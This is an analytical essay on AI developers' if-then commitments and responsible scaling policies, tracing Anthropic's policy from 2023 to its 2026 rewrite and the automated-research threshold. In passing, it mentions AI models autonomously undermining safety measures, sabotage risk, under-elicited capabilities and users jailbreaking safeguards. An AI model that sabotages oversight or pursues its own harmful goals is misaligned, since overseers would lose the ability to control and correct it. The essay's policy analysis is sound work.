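METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, formulated the idea of if-then commitments in early 2023 with advisers including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, according to a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped define the idea and publicly argued for it. He has disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

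These promises were first called "responsible scaling policies", where scaling means making models more capable, usually by training them with more computing power. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to state which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue, which safeguards it would need, and how it would test for those capabilities. It also asked developers to be ready to pause if their safeguards fell behind, and to let outsiders check that they were keeping their word.

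Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and put its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic had to tighten its security before training such a model, and could release it only after experts had tried and failed to misuse it. It hadn't yet written the rules for level 4 but promised to do so before training a level 3 model. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for the approach, Anthropic called its promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

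OpenAI followed in December with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in May 2024.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Misuse, starting with biological weapons; self-copying | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological weapons; cyberattacks; speeding up AI research |
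| When to test | After every 4x increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | After every 2x increase or a major breakthrough | Aim of every 6x increase, and every 3 months of fine-tuning |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above "medium" risk, no further development above "high", both measured with safeguards on | Put the model on hold, or "implement additional protocols" |
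| Exception for rivals | Extreme emergency | None | None |

The last column is the loosest. Google DeepMind's additional protocols could include more precise tests, so the company didn't have to stop. It had also listed safeguards but had not yet matched them to capabilities, so the "then" half of its commitment was mostly unspecified.

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, sixteen companies signed a joint pledge at a summit in Seoul. They included Meta, Microsoft, xAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish the point at which a severe risk became intolerable, and would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below it. Each would set its own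 thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The next day 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined the company pledge by February 2025.

### Karnofsky's example

In a primer published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky explained in detail how one commitment would work. He began with the tripwire capability, which triggers the safeguards when a model acquires it. He feared a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, since very few people have that expertise and fewer still want to use it. He considered a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no special training. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person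 a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage.

The developer then has to find out whether a model is near the tripwire. An ideal experiment would recruit people like the one in the example, give half of them the model and the other half only search engines and textbooks, and compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run this experiment, because success would mean releasing a weapon. It would also be slow and expensive. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, ruling out a success rate above 10% takes 29 independent attempts without a success. Those attempts would take about six months and, at $50,000 each, cost about $1.5 million, not including the comparison group.

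Karnofsky described cheaper substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks that are as hard as the real ones but use harmless materials. In another experiment, a human expert would play the part of a future AI model and advise volunteers over a chat service. This would reveal where novices get stuck, and researchers could turn the expert's answers into quick automatic tests, but it can't show what any existing model can do. The cheapest option is to give the model exam questions in chemistry and biology, as most tests in 2024 did.

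Developers test models only occasionally, so a model could cross the tripwire between two tests. They therefore add a safety buffer, setting the warning threshold at a lower level of capability than the one they fear. Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured the buffer in effective compute, roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved.

Suppose the tripwire lies at 600 units of effective compute. With Anthropic's intended buffer of 6x, the alarm goes off at 100. A model at 99 units doesn't set it off, and the next test comes at four times that level, 396 units, still well below the tripwire. Google DeepMind planned the same buffer but aimed to test only after each 6x increase, so its next test would come at 594 units, with almost no room for error. But if the tests were harder than intended and the alarm went off only at 200 units, Anthropic could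 test at 199, get no alarm, and next test at 796, after the model had crossed the tripwire.

Once the alarm goes off, the developer needs two safeguards. The first is a way of releasing the model so that even a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 users could still get round this with jailbreaks, which are particular patterns of dialogue. The developer could add monitoring, remove some of the model's knowledge, and employ a "red team" to try to break the defences. The second safeguard is security for the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who steals them can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse.

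A developer that can't provide both safeguards shouldn't release the model or even store it. In practice this means pausing further development when the warning signs appear, because finishing training would leave the developer with a model to store.

### Who has to prove what

A developer needs no permission until a model crosses the tripwire. The developer then has to show that its safeguards are adequate before going ahead. The 1991 banking law also shifted the burden of proof when a measurement crossed a threshold, but a bank's capital can be read from its accounts, whereas a developer has to infer a model's capability from tests.

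It matters who has the burden of proof when test results are unclear. Suppose a model answers biology questions better than most graduates. That doesn't prove it could guide a novice through months of laboratory work, so if evaluators had to prove danger, the developer could carry on. Karnofsky's tests instead give the model a much easier task than the one he is worried about. If the model does badly, the developer can argue that it must be far from the tripwire. If it does well, the developer can no longer argue this and has to run a harder test or prepare the safeguards. The developer therefore carries part of the burden well before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

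Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause training and study the model if it triggered a warning test before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic could resume without the safeguards only if it found that the test had been too cautious, wrote new tests, and amended the policy with its board's approval. If the model was close to the next level, training would stop until the safeguards existed. If it was already past that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

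Easy tests stop being useful once models pass them. Karnofsky (2024) therefore proposed "limit evals" in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. These are the hardest tests that a developer could practically run within a year or so. In one, a model would try to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model had the capability and act accordingly. Models that pass the easy tests but not the limit evals fall in a grey zone, where the developer can't make a good case that the risk is low and nobody can make a convincing case that it is high.

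A failed test is evidence of inability only if the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. Anthropic planned to give its models five sample tasks related to self-copying, with ten tries at each and a budget of about $1,000 per try. One success in ten tries would count as a pass, and passing half the tasks would set off the alarm. If the tries were independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each try would pass any given task with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and would set off the alarm about 77% of the time. The test is fairly sensitive for such a weak model, but it would still miss the model nearly a quarter of the time.

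Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 in early 2024, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, show how hard it can be to measure what a model can do. In one trial, people using a version of the model without safeguards answered harmful biology questions faster and a little more accurately than people with only internet search. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its alarm level, and its outside experts agreed. But the model did worse than an earlier one on some tests of biological design, and Anthropic suspected that its testers had failed to bring out everything the model could do.

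Developers also judged their own results. At OpenAI, an internal safety group made recommendations, the chief executive or someone he named decided, and the board could overrule the decision. Under the framework, the safety group couldn't block a decision by withholding its advice. Similarly, steamboat owners before 1852 had to have their boats inspected but chose the inspectors. All three companies mentioned some role for outsiders, such as audits, but AI auditing was hardly an established profession in 2024.

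### Agreeing on conditions instead of dates

The main political argument for if-then commitments was that people who disagreed about when AI would become dangerous could still agree on what to do if it did. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm from a model with the tripwire capability. Installing them now is worthwhile only if the next model has more than a 10% chance of having the capability. An engineer who puts the chance at 80% would install them now and a sceptic who puts it at 2% would wait, but both should accept a promise to install them if the capability appears. Even the sceptic should support spending $5 million on tests for the capability, because a 2% chance of saving $900 million (the harm prevented minus the cost of the safeguards) is worth $18 million.

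In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) hoped if-then commitments would win over people who found the risks far-fetched, people who expected safety research to keep up, and people who cared more about America's lead over other countries. Companies as different as Anthropic, Meta and Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul pledge, which is some evidence that he was right.

But the engineer and the sceptic agree only because the example assumes the same $1 billion in harm for both. If the sceptic thinks that a model with the capability would do little harm, because the materials are hard to get or the police would catch the plotters, the two will find it no easier to agree on the condition than on the date. Loose wording could also hide this disagreement. In 2024, a company's promise to act when a model "significantly" helped an amateur was still fairly vague.

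### Paying only if the danger appears

If the capability never arrives, an if-then commitment requires the developer only to run the tests. Karnofsky wanted to reserve tripwires for cases in which this advantage would matter. In his later paper he looked for threats that had a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion, and whose safeguards would be hard to put in place. Where a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer should adopt it as soon as the risk looks plausible. He left out dangers that society could handle as they came, such as AI-assisted fraud at scale, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents.

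If-then commitments save less than they seem to, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company needs two years to make its security strong enough and gets six months' warning of the capability that requires it. The company can start work now and pay whether or not the capability appears, or it can wait and then hold the model back for eighteen months. Sceptics would object to the first choice, and a company with competitors would find the second very painful. The commitments do postpone the costs of restricting a model, such as turning away customers or losing sales during a delay.

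Supporters presented this need for preparation as an advantage. A company that expects a capability in two years can work backwards to decide how many security engineers to hire this year. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for level 3. This hiring is evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does. In its announcement, Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", since a company that solved the safety problems first could release its next model first. That race depends on rivals keeping similar promises, because otherwise they could release models sooner by skipping the safeguards.

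### A trial run for regulators

Karnofsky expected companies to publish and refine their own commitments for a year or two. Industry standards and outside audits would follow, and governments might be able to put successful practices into law as early as 2026. Regulators had written the chemical and nuclear rules without trying them out first, and often had to change them after firms had built their plants.

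The voluntary commitments did serve in part as a trial run for regulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and partly on what the companies' policies had in common. But the trial run covered only the easier parts. By the end of 2024 companies had written thresholds and run tests, and none of the three leading developers had announced that a model had reached a level that required a pause. Regulators could copy the format of the commitments, but they had no evidence yet that a company would keep one when doing so became hard. The idea's originators also remained cautious in their advice. In a 2025 submission to the US government, METR asked officials to prepare and consider requirements for stronger security above some threshold of capability, "as future circumstances may warrant".

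### The limits that Karnofsky accepted

Karnofsky didn't think voluntary promises would be enough. In the Carnegie Endowment primer he wrote that nobody should expect them to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He expected that as models became cheaper to build, more companies would enter, and it would become less likely that all of them followed the same practices. He also warned that if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not yet be good enough to contain them.

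He accepted that nobody could ever completely rule out a tripwire capability, because a developer might improve a model after testing it, or someone might find a better way to use it. People who think the danger is huge and imminent will therefore never find the approach cautious enough. On the other side, some people share Thierer's doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the benefits of a new technology in advance.

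If-then commitments suit dangers that come as a few separate catastrophes, where responding afterwards is too late. For harms that build up through many smaller incidents, Karnofsky thought it might be better to react to problems as people notice them. His distinction closely follows the conditions under which economists thought reactive rules work. It also means a company could keep an if-then commitment and still do a great deal of ordinary harm, which would be a matter for the courts or other rules.

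The developer of an open model publishes its weights and can't take them back, and users can remove its safeguards. Releasing one is therefore irreversible, like building Arrow and Fisher's dam. This is a reason for a rule against publishing the weights of any model with the tripwire capability. But open models also let outside researchers study AI without depending on the companies, and Karnofsky thought some risks might justify tighter security for a closed model but not the loss of an open one.

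### Should evaluators have to find the danger?

Some AI safety advocates objected in 2023 that companies would treat a model as safe whenever a small team of testers found nothing wrong with it. They wanted developers to prove safety to a government body, as drug companies do. AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* lists the same complaint, that RSPs shift the burden of proof onto people worried about safety.

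Opponents of the drug model replied that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like for an AI model, so a strict rule would amount to a ban on development, while a looser one might produce thousands of pages of paperwork about something easier to prove than safety. This is a good objection to requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a poor one to requiring developers to supply evidence. Tests that rule out a capability already require developers to do that to some extent. Opponents also pointed to the FDA's record of holding back useful medicines.

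Anthropic's policy admitted that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today", but it suggested that at level 4 the company would need an "affirmative case" that its models would not try on their own to undermine its safety measures. OpenAI likewise wanted "dependable evidence" that a model at its "critical" level would not start dangerous tasks without instructions. Both companies accepted something like a nuclear operator's burden for their most capable future models and left current ones under the lighter rule. Anthropic's announcement compared its policy with safety testing of cars and aircraft before sale. American carmakers certify their own cars to federal standards, while an airliner needs the government's approval. In 2023 Anthropic's arrangement was much closer to the carmakers', but it had no federal standards to meet.

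### Thresholds without numbers

None of the three companies attached a probability to its thresholds. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticised this and recommended an absolute limit on risk, with a government or industry body setting standard definitions. A relative threshold can mislead. Raising the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in a million to 10 in a million is a tenfold increase, while raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 only doubles it but adds more than a hundred times as much risk.

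Anthropic used a relative threshold but excluded other companies' language models from the comparison. Otherwise each developer could have argued that its model added nothing to what a rival's already offered. By October 2024, Anthropic had promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

The companies replied that the science wasn't ready. OpenAI called its own risk levels speculative, and Anthropic wrote that experts disagreed about which threats were realistic and how to test for them. Karnofsky argued that thorough analysis could take years, and that companies building more capable models without a cost-benefit analysis shouldn't wait for one before promising safeguards. He was right that a rough threshold is better than none. But nuclear engineers can estimate total risk from records of how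 often parts such as diesel generators fail, and in 2024 AI developers had no similar records. Without an estimate of total risk, outsiders can't check whether a company set its threshold too high. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework but thought its "critical" thresholds seemed too high and that it depended on the company honouring its spirit.

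Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, put the chance that Anthropic's level 3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". He also estimated that very good policies, effectively implemented, might cut the risk from AI about tenfold. He accepted that people could reasonably refuse to call a private company "responsible" if it caused a 1% risk of human extinction. By the formula B/(B + L), a 1% risk is acceptable only if extinction would be less than 99 times as bad as the technology would be good. Most people would surely put the ratio far higher.

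One commenter thought the tenfold figure was far too high. He thought that even a strong international treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%, because making advanced AI safe might be too hard to achieve during a pause of a few years. Christiano answered that he was imagining international regulation, and that good policies would force a much longer pause if the problem proved that hard. His estimate therefore applies to a worldwide, enforced system that stops dangerous development for as long as necessary. It has little bearing on the voluntary policies that existed when he wrote.

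### Did conditional promises crowd out a pause?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Critics worried that responsible scaling policies gave companies and governments a comfortable alternative. After such complaints, METR edited its page in October to say that it didn't intend the policies as a substitute for regulation. In a note, METR explained that some readers had also feared it would seem to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate global one.

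The two best-known defenders of if-then commitments said they would have preferred a global pause if the world could agree on one. In his 2023 post, Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by AI systems with the wrong goals at between 10% and 90% if developers built such systems soon and in roughly the current way. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would halt work on more capable models and on the most useful chips. He worried about a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs that left companies free to improve their chips and methods, because progress after the ban ended might be faster than if nobody had paused. Christiano added that a pause only in the West could move development to countries with laxer rules.

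In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strict global pause. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this support would survive a halt to chip improvements long enough to matter, which might effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia. A third commenter wondered how much Karnofsky's financial interests explained his preference for conditional promises over a pause now. Karnofsky had disclosed those interests, so readers could take them into account, and Christiano reached much the same position, but neither fact shows that the position is right.

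Karnofsky argued that the companies' promises would do little damage to stricter proposals, because politicians would treat them as a minimum if the public wanted strong rules. If the public didn't, a promise to pause under some conditions was better than nothing. This seems plausible for politicians who have already made up their minds, but undecided ones might see a published safety policy as a reason to wait. Christiano wrote that he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder, but his impression from people with more policy experience was that they would help. The evidence from 2023 can't settle this, since nobody can observe what would have happened to calls for a pause without the policies.

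### Escape clauses

A company that keeps its commitment may lose ground to one that never made any. If only careful developers stop, careless ones will have the most capable models. The idea's originators therefore recommended an escape clause that lets a company drop its commitment if less careful competitors are pulling ahead.

Under METR's demanding version, a company could continue only if it believed that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including pressing hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe, and would remain accountable for going ahead. Karnofsky's primer points to METR's wording but also gives a much looser example, in which a company may stop complying if someone outside the system is close to building more capable models.

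Under the looser wording, one company without a commitment could lead all the others to drop theirs. Suppose companies A and B have signed and company C hasn't. C gets close to overtaking A, so A drops its commitment. A is now a developer without a commitment too, so if it is close to overtaking B, B may also drop its commitment. METR's conditions make this chain less likely, because few companies would want to announce to customers and regulators that their product was dangerous. But the company itself decides whether it has exhausted the alternatives, and it does so when stopping would harm it most.

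A promise without an escape clause, such as OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's, may be no firmer than one with it. Each company could amend its framework, and a company about to lose to a reckless rival would probably do so. With an escape clause, outsiders at least know in advance when the promise will no longer hold and what the company must admit then.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a narrow exception to its rules. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI would help with the defence. The company would loosen its rules in such a case only after consulting governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. For ordinary changes it needed only its board's approval, after consulting a trust set up to protect its public mission. Christiano called this much better than nothing but wanted independent oversight.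 Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post supporting the change, said the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, although the example in the first version was a rogue state and not a commercial rival.

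## What happened when AI models neared the thresholds, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic used its level 3 safeguards for the first time, on its new model, Claude Opus 4. It had no proof that the model could help an amateur make a chemical or biological weapon. But according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had since October 2024 required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the threshold, and it could no longer make a good one. Unclear evidence counted against the company, as it does against a drug maker or a reactor owner.

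The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also rewarded people who reported jailbreaks, and it limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had narrowed the security standard the company was about to meet, so that level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that many people were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through a theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, later wrote that some people had expected the standard to cover skilled employees with authorised access, which he thought unrealistic in the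 time available. The reasoning may well be right, but the company both set the standard and decided whether it had met it.

Karnofsky still counts the episode as a partial success. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that blocking jailbreaks took work from many teams with other priorities, and that the company wouldn't have managed it without a public goal. One commenter on the post thought the result didn't amount to much because he believed about ten hours of effort would jailbreak any model, though he said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Even if he is right, the written threshold changed what the company worked on, but Karnofsky was unsure whether those uses of the model deserved so much of its effort.

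### A laboratory trial that settled neither question

Once the safeguards were in place, Anthropic looked for better evidence of how much its models could help an amateur. It supported an extensive laboratory trial and in February 2026 described the results as ambiguous, without giving figures.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published the same month, shows how a careful experiment can be inconclusive. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, but the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied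 the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Anyone who had to prove either that the models helped or that they didn't would fail with this result, because the range includes both 1, which means no effect, and more than a doubling. Karnofsky's example of a tripwire was a 10% chance of success for an amateur, and four successes in 77 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11.5%. The comparison is loose, since someone who completes these tasks is still a long way from having a weapon.

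A larger trial would narrow the range but take longer. Anthropic complained that by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. A drug company doesn't have this problem, because its drug doesn't change between the trial and the sale.

### Why the grey zone defeats a double-purpose trigger

More than nine months after the safeguards took effect, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the level of risk remained unclear.

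This was a serious problem for the policy because Anthropic had wanted each threshold both to make the company install safeguards in time and to give governments and other developers a reason to act. These purposes need different standards of proof. The $100 million safeguards in the earlier example are worth installing once the probability of the tripwire capability passes 10%. Suppose legislators would restrict a whole industry only on something like "clear and convincing" evidence, or a probability of about 75%. If the probability is 40%, the company should install the safeguards, but legislators won't impose restrictions.

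Moving the threshold doesn't help. If the company waits for 75%, it leaves the public unprotected in the meantime. If it acts at 10% and calls for regulation, it must rely on evidence most legislators will find weak.

The gap mattered little in 2025 because level 3 safeguards were affordable and Anthropic could install them without anyone else's agreement. At higher levels, the policy might have required Anthropic to pause for years while rivals carried on. Karnofsky thought that a company that paused in the grey zone would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He also thought that METR's original escape clause, under which a company would announce that its work was no longer safe, had assumed clearer evidence than anyone was likely to have.

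The grey zone is wide partly because no law assigns the burden of proof. Under the 1962 drug law, an application with ambiguous results fails, and the FDA doesn't have to persuade Congress that the drug is dangerous. Karnofsky had hoped policymakers would take the same attitude to AI, but he concluded that he had overestimated their willingness to do so.

### The pressure to declare a threshold uncrossed

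The policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed the next threshold, since declaring that one had would have obliged the company to pause or slow down sharply. People inside the company understood the next levels to require protection against hackers working for governments, and the research organisation RAND had called its own top standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years.

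Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. His account is credible partly because it is unflattering to his employer, although it also supports the change he was defending.

The thresholds for AI research left much room for such pressure. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case about the danger of models pursuing harmful goals once a model could fully do the job of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

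Banking law has the same weakness. In 2008, for example, a senior official let IndyMac backdate new capital. Harsher consequences give people more reason to dispute borderline cases. Regulators can reduce this effect by giving the decision to someone who doesn't bear the consequences, whereas Anthropic made the consequence milder.

### Version 3 of the policy

Anthropic released version 3 on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. Version 3.4 was still current in mid-November. The company justified the rewrite by arguing that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful developers will set the pace, which is the same worry that motivates escape clauses.

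The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If the company can't keep the risk acceptable | Don't train or release the model | Describe the risk and justify any decision to go ahead |
| Models that help people with basic training make known biological weapons | Level 3 safeguards | Level 3 safeguards or stronger |
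| Security against government-backed thieves | Required at a later capability level | Advice to the industry |
| Case that a model won't pursue harmful goals of its own | Required once a model could do a junior researcher's job | Advice to the industry |
| Plans for better safeguards | Lists of requirements for the next levels | A public roadmap of goals that don't bind the company |

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it is developing a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better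 safeguard if the cost is similar, but not necessarily to delay a model while it does so.

Both delays depend on evidence about other companies, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. Doubt used to be a reason to hold a model back, but now neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are. The company can still pause in other cases and has written that it would strongly consider doing so.

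Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company grades in public. One was for its own methods to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Karnofsky thinks goals that are hard but achievable push a company more than impossible ones do. A company that sets its own goals can choose easy ones, although Anthropic had been only moderately confident of meeting this one.

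### From meeting a standard to describing the risk

The other new element is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers released models and the most important internal ones. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after the safeguards and explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify it. If the company argues that its models add little to a danger that rivals create anyway, it must also compare itself with those rivals and describe what it has done to press for regulation. In that case, the board and the company's public-benefit trust must approve the report. If it does not make this argument, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

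Anthropic's old policy required it to stop by default unless it could show either that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards met the standard. Version 3 requires it to describe the risk honestly and lets it continue by default. Under a similar rule, the owner of the Byron nuclear plant could have described its doubts about its contractors' work in 1984 and still started the reactors.

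Karnofsky saw an advantage in Risk Reports. A company writing a safety case has to argue that its system meets a standard, but in a Risk Report it can admit that the risk is high without having to stop. However, a safety case can fail, while the policy sets no conditions under which a Risk Report fails. In May, in its original review of the February report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support the claim that catastrophic risk was very low. Such a finding can embarrass the company, but the policy attaches no penalty to it.

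Anthropic still recommends that the industry put the burden of proof on developers. Under its proposal, developers of highly capable models would make a strong argument that their models won't cause a catastrophe, and outside bodies would decide whether the argument is good enough. Karnofsky compared this to the FDA. Anthropic supports a precautionary regime that covers all developers but declines to follow one alone.

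### Was it ever a commitment?

Some people were angry because they had understood the earlier policy as a promise to pause. A commenter on Karnofsky's post reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He said they dismissed his warning that Anthropic couldn't protect its models from government hackers and would end up changing the rule. He accepted that the text had always allowed revisions but still thought the company had broken a meaningful promise.

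Other critics argued more generally that a company that can rewrite its promise whenever it likes has promised to pause for a dangerous model only if its leaders still think pausing is a good idea. They therefore thought the first version should have been presented as a statement of current intentions.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the false impression. But he didn't accept that the company could revise the policy at any time, because the rewrite he first pushed for in February 2025 had taken a year. He argued that binding promises about a fast-changing technology can force a company into actions that don't make anyone safer. He thought the old policy had worked mainly because falling short of a public goal is embarrassing, and that the new goals would still have that effect.

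A promise that takes a year of argument to change is some constraint on a company, but it is least reliable when it matters most. The company dropped its promise to pause when its leaders expected to be within about two years of the level that would trigger it. Congress put the 1991 triggers for banks into law so that a bank couldn't loosen them as its capital fell.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the AI governance research institute GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund give a mixed verdict, which is their own and not the institute's. Their first reaction was negative because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They became more positive after considering the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have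 fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which the second version had already widened to cover ordinary competitors, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an open admission to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

They still thought Anthropic could have made firmer commitments, such as promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have put it far behind its rivals. They also argued that a company that blames the lack of regulation ought to push harder for regulation.

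The dispute was still going in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3 in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered by citing decisions that had cost it money, such as delaying a model and filtering biology questions aggressively. His examples show that the company sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but not whether it would do so under a rule it had written in advance.

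### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Karnofsky had described this kind of announcement as extremely damaging under the old policy. The threshold is met if either AI models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

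Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods, a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled if the company makes that gain in one year. The July revision added that steady progress doesn't count, even if AI is the only thing keeping it from slowing down.

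Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. In the example, that factor gives a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

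The measurement is too rough for a difference of 0.03 to be meaningful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports METR's later estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought after reading the evidence that the company had already crossed the threshold. Unlike the biological threshold, this one is numerical, but it can still be unclear whether a company has crossed it.

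On 9 November, Anthropic stated in the safety documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had probably not met the threshold. The next day, in an amended filing for its public share offering, the company stated that it had met the threshold on the basis of future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. But Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the decision on Mythos 5.2 because METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 with a model of similar ability.

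Using a forecast makes sense because a test result shows acceleration only after the research that caused it, but it also makes the claim hard to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

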